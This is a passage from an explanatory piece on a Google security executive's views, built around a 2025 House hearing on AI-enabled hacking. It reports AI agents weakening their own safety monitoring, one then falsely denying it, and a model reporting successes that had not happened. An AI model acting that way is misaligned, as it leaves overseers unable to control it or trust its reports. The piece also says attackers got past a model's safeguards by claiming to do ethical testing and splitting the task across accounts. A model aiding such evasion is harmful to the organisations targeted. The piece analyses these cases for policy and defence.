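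Michael Coates, a former chief information security officer who now invests in security companies, raised this problem beside Hansen at the December 2025 hearing. For many organisations, he said in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the difficulty had long been "the inability to patch and remediate quickly", rather than a failure to notice flaws. By his figures, organisations fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws in edge devices, the firewalls and similar equipment between their networks and the internet. They took a median of 32 days, while the median time to mass exploitation was 5 days.

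Those two medians may not describe the same set of flaws, so subtracting one from the other gives only a rough figure, but the gap is still very large. If an AI wrote a perfect patch within an hour, a hospital that took 32 days to install it would still be exposed for a month.

Describing SAIF's automated defences to Congress, Hansen said that the vast majority of successful attacks exploit legacy systems, and that AI can help organisations modernise. But a month later he told CTech that he expected organisations with legacy software to become more exposed in 2026, because their options are limited. He also expected the gap to widen between them and organisations investing in modern defences. AI may therefore not help all defenders equally, and a small hospital could fall further behind attackers even if Google pulls ahead of them.

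Lohn saw some grounds for hope because attackers are already fast, which leaves defenders more room to improve, especially in getting fixes installed widely. AI could also give small organisations capable defenders that they cannot afford today. Coates, too, wanted defences that rely more on automation, because people alone would struggle to keep up.

The best available figures for 2026 favour the attackers. Google counted 22 zero-days exploited in August, according to Otto, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The August figure covers only one month and includes only attacks that somebody detected, so better detection may account for part of the rise. AI did not necessarily find all 22, either. Some of the activity is also less serious than it looks. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days after vendors patched two flaws in PHP, a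 language used to build websites, on 21 October, but most of them did not work. Google also has a commercial interest, since *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents the November warning together with Google's own Gemini-based defences. Still, the figures have moved in the opposite direction from what Hansen's arithmetic predicted in 2023.

SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) is more pessimistic, predicting that new software will introduce flaws as fast as defenders patch the old ones. Google scans every code change, which stops flaws before release. This is a good answer for companies that can copy it, but it doesn't help with a ten-year-old firewall whose manufacturer no longer issues patches.

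## What does he ask of governments, companies and users, and which AI risks does he stress?

In September 2025 Anthropic caught hackers using its AI model Claude to break into other organisations. It concluded that the Chinese state was behind them and published a report in November. Three Republican chairmen in the House of Representatives then asked Anthropic, Google and Quantum XChange, which sells encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, to send witnesses to a hearing on 17 December. The chairmen argued in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony Following Report of AI-Assisted* (2025) that a foreign state could now carry out such attacks with American AI that anyone can buy, even when the provider has strong safeguards.

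Hansen testified for Google alongside Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities; Eddy Zervigon, the chief executive of Quantum XChange; and Michael Coates, an investor and former security chief.

### The campaign that prompted the hearing

Graham described the operation in testimony published by the House Committee on Homeland Security. The hackers gave Claude about 30 targets, including foreign governments and global companies. Claude scouted their networks, looked for weak points with ordinary security tools, tried to break in, and sorted what it stole by its value to a spy. Graham estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, about as much as ten people under one manager.

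Most of the break-ins failed. Claude sometimes invented passwords or reported successes that had not happened, so the hackers had to check its results. They also had to approve the important steps, such as moving from scouting to attack. To get past Claude's safeguards, they told it they were running ethical security tests and divided the job among many accounts so each piece looked harmless. Anthropic noticed within two weeks of the first attack it could confirm.

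### What Hansen and Graham asked for

Hansen asked Congress for very little legislation. In his prepared statement, he called for governments, companies and universities to work together and for industry-wide security standards, offering SAIF and CoSAI as Google's contribution. He described attackers in that statement as "experimenting with" AI-enabled malware, but in the shorter version he read to the members, he said they were "deploying" it.

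Among other things, Graham wanted Congress to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation permanent. The centre, part of the US Commerce Department, already tests Claude before release under a voluntary agreement.

| Subject | Graham | Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Write the government's testing centre into law | Described Google's own testing; made no request |
| Information about attacks | New channels between AI companies and government | Renew the 2015 information-sharing law; share more within each industry |
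| Advanced chips for China | Keep strict export controls | Did not comment |
| Standards | Have the largest developers publish how they test for and reduce national security risks | Industry standards for building and deploying AI |
| First priority for the Department of Homeland Security | Channels for threat intelligence; a list of infrastructure to protect | "Modernization" |

The gaps in Hansen's column don't show that he opposed Graham's requests. Two Democrats attacked President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. One questioned Graham about it, and the other invited the whole panel to respond. Graham and Coates shared their concern, but Hansen did not comment on it. He did tell the committee that Google does no AI research in mainland China and has no data centres there, but he did not suggest making this a rule for other companies.

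The two men had similar views on information sharing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share details of attacks, was due to expire on 30 January 2026. Asked about a long-term renewal, Hansen said Google was "very supportive" and that he would go further. He wanted more attention for industry-specific sharing centres, such as those for health care and energy, because AI increasingly acts at "the human layer" and every industry's work is different.

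Hansen's one-word priority, modernisation, follows from his belief that most attackers get in through old systems. It also benefits his employer, which sells the replacements. Representative Dale Strong asked whether moving so much sensitive government work to the cloud creates a new, widespread risk. Hansen replied that the cloud was helping to replace old technology, but said the market needs competition. He is probably right that a neglected server under a desk is less safe than a well-run data centre. But Strong had asked about concentration, and a failure at one cloud provider could disrupt far more government work at once than the failure of a single neglected server.

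Representative Troy Carter asked Hansen why the United States should coordinate its AI guidance with allies. Hansen recalled visiting Poland soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, when Ukrainian grain had to be moved between trains at the border because Soviet-era tracks have a different gauge. He wanted American technology to be "the railroad gauge of the 21st Century" and called this a matter of national security.

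No one at the House session put forward a concrete legislative proposal, according to LaCasse in *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2025) reported that both parties were still working out how regulating AI threats would work. Representative Andy Ogles, who chaired the session, proposed a working group with industry.

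Representative James Walkinshaw later sent written questions. He asked Graham how to keep AI safe as computing hardware changes, and Graham repeated his case for testing, intelligence sharing and chip controls. Hansen's three questions were all about cloud computing, which left him less room to discuss policy. He described Google Cloud's products, including its security chips and default encryption. On AI, he wrote that Google reviews risks both in the model and in each product that uses it, because those risks can differ, and that it releases models privately first to collect feedback.

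### Rules and tradeoffs

Hansen came closest to endorsing regulation in July 2023, when he told Venables that the most advanced models would need care, "including potential new regulatory requirements". He also said that government and industry agreed that policy, business and technology needed guardrails. These remarks, like the rest of that exchange, are best read as Google's position.

Hansen was more guarded on the Snyk podcast that October. When Podjarny asked whether SAIF might become a foundation for regulation, he called it "a contribution to the discussion" that each country would have to finish for itself. He warned against fixing the rules at one point in time. A 2023 law listing approved defences against prompt injection, for instance, would have left out most of what companies now know about agents.

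By March 2025 he was worried that governments were doing too little. He told Brunswick Review that private companies were leading on questions of safety and society, but that "we need the public sector to lead" and accept some tradeoffs. Otherwise, he said, fewer people would get new medicines for chronic illnesses, and there would be fewer advances in fusion and power generation.

This is a fair point, and regulators easily overlook the harm done by delay because nobody can identify the patient whom a delayed drug would have saved. But Hansen doesn't say which harms the public should accept in exchange, or how large they might be. His training in banking is less help here than he suggests, because a bank that takes a bad risk loses its own money first and then has to explain itself to a regulator. If a government accepts a risk from AI, the people harmed may have had no part in the decision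 and no share of the gain.

At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked what regulation would ensure that AI products have adequate guardrails, and whether the country shouldn't set a baseline. Hansen could have explained what government leadership would involve, but he answered in one sentence about SAIF and CoSAI, which are voluntary industry initiatives. Magaziner's time was up, so nobody pressed him. The answer was odd because Hansen had complained nine months earlier that the private sector was taking the lead.

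### Learning by use

When CTech's Omer Kabir asked what policymakers still misunderstand about AI, Hansen replied that many "simply don't use it enough to have a meaningful discussion". He also wanted doctors to try it, because he is not a doctor and cannot judge what it should do in medicine. Kabir objected that medicine was too sensitive, but Hansen called it a perfect example. He wanted doctors to experiment in their personal lives, where they could learn what AI does well and badly without involving a patient.

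In Brunswick Review, he gave the same advice to ordinary people worried about their security and warned them to choose their supplier carefully during the AI "gold rush".

The hearing gave him some support. The chairmen's announcement had described the Chinese operation as an attack on Anthropic itself. Graham explained that nobody had broken into the company, yet Representative Morgan Luttrell later asked whether the hackers were now "sleeping inside the program". Magaziner thought that any request to find vulnerabilities should be flagged immediately. Someone who has used a chatbot to check code would know that programmers routinely make this request, and that such a rule would mostly flag them.

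Personal use is a poor way to learn about rare failures, however. Suppose an assistant makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 requests. A politician who sends it 20 requests a day for a month has about a 6% chance of seeing one, and will probably come away reassured. A hospital group that sends 10,000 requests a day should expect one daily. Trying an assistant also doesn't show how it handles a malicious email unless somebody sends one. Policymakers need systematic testing for that, of the kind Graham wanted Congress to make permanent.

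Hansen's advice to doctors reflects his belief that each sector must manage its own risks, because a programmer working on a model can't know what matters in a hospital or a control tower, which may tolerate different risks. He told Brunswick Review that industries should protect themselves against bad outcomes, not against "AI per se". At the hearing, he gave the examples of a credit card customer who asks for an alert on any transaction over $100 and a hospital that might write a policy on which heart rates are dangerous under which conditions. He thinks an AI model would monitor the patient better than a person would, because it can interpret the written policy.

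That is sensible for risks that arise inside a hospital or a bank, but in the Claude campaign the hackers used one model to attack many kinds of organisation and disguised each step. A hospital among the targets would have seen only its own intrusion, while Anthropic could connect the accounts and see the whole operation. This limits how much each sector can do for itself, so some of the responsibility has to stay with the companies that run the models. Hansen would presumably agree that they share responsibility, since Google monitors misuse of Gemini.

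### Artificial general intelligence and loss of control

Hansen warned that artificial general intelligence could distract security staff, and his concern was how they spend their time. He said in the same answer that new AI threats "must be addressed", and he did not say that such AI was impossible, distant or harmless.

Coates had similar priorities. He told the committee that AI's most immediate effect on security was to cut the time, cost and skill an attack requires, and that entirely new threats mattered less for now. When Ogles asked the witnesses what kept them up at night, Graham said he feared the day when models do things too sophisticated for the best human experts to understand. Hansen cited the 2009 Chinese break-in at Google and the difficulty of defending so much old software.

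Hansen's column of February 2026 puts "loss of control" first among four AI risks, ahead of the supply chain, data, and inputs and outputs. He means that a company might lose control of how people use AI in part of its business. For example, a marketing team might connect an agent to the customer database without telling the security team. He calls this "an issue of governance" and recommends rules covering product launches, software development and other business procedures.

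AI safety researchers usually use the phrase differently, to mean a system that acts against its operators' intentions, even if they know where it is running and have approved its use. Hansen's column doesn't draw this distinction, but a Google paper lists "rogue actions", in which an agent does something unintended or harmful, as one of two key risks, according to *Recent Discussions of Agentic Security*, a podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss.

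There is a good case for his emphasis. Mandiant warned in September 2026 that a single poisoned data source or software component can make a trusted agent act against its owner, and recommended strict identity controls for agents and close monitoring of their behaviour. These governance measures help regardless of why an agent misbehaves. They are also practical for Hansen's readers, most of whom buy their models and so can restrict what a model does but cannot retrain it.

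A harder test came in October 2026, when OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the agents might just have been too persistent, but it had no satisfying explanation.

Good governance would probably have stopped or exposed what OpenAI described. Banks do not let the person who makes a trade also approve it, and a company can likewise keep its monitoring system out of an agent's reach. It can also keep logs that the agent cannot alter, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's own account of what it did. Hansen spent most of his career around controls of this kind.

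His framing is still too narrow for a company that builds models. These agents were doing authorised work, and no attacker is known to have tricked them. A launch review could have approved every step and missed the problem, which was how the agents interpreted their instructions. Preventing it requires finding out why a model treats an ordinary request as permission to switch off its supervision, and whether training made that more likely. Google can investigate this because it trains Gemini, whereas a bank that rents a model can't, but Hansen's column recommends only better governance.
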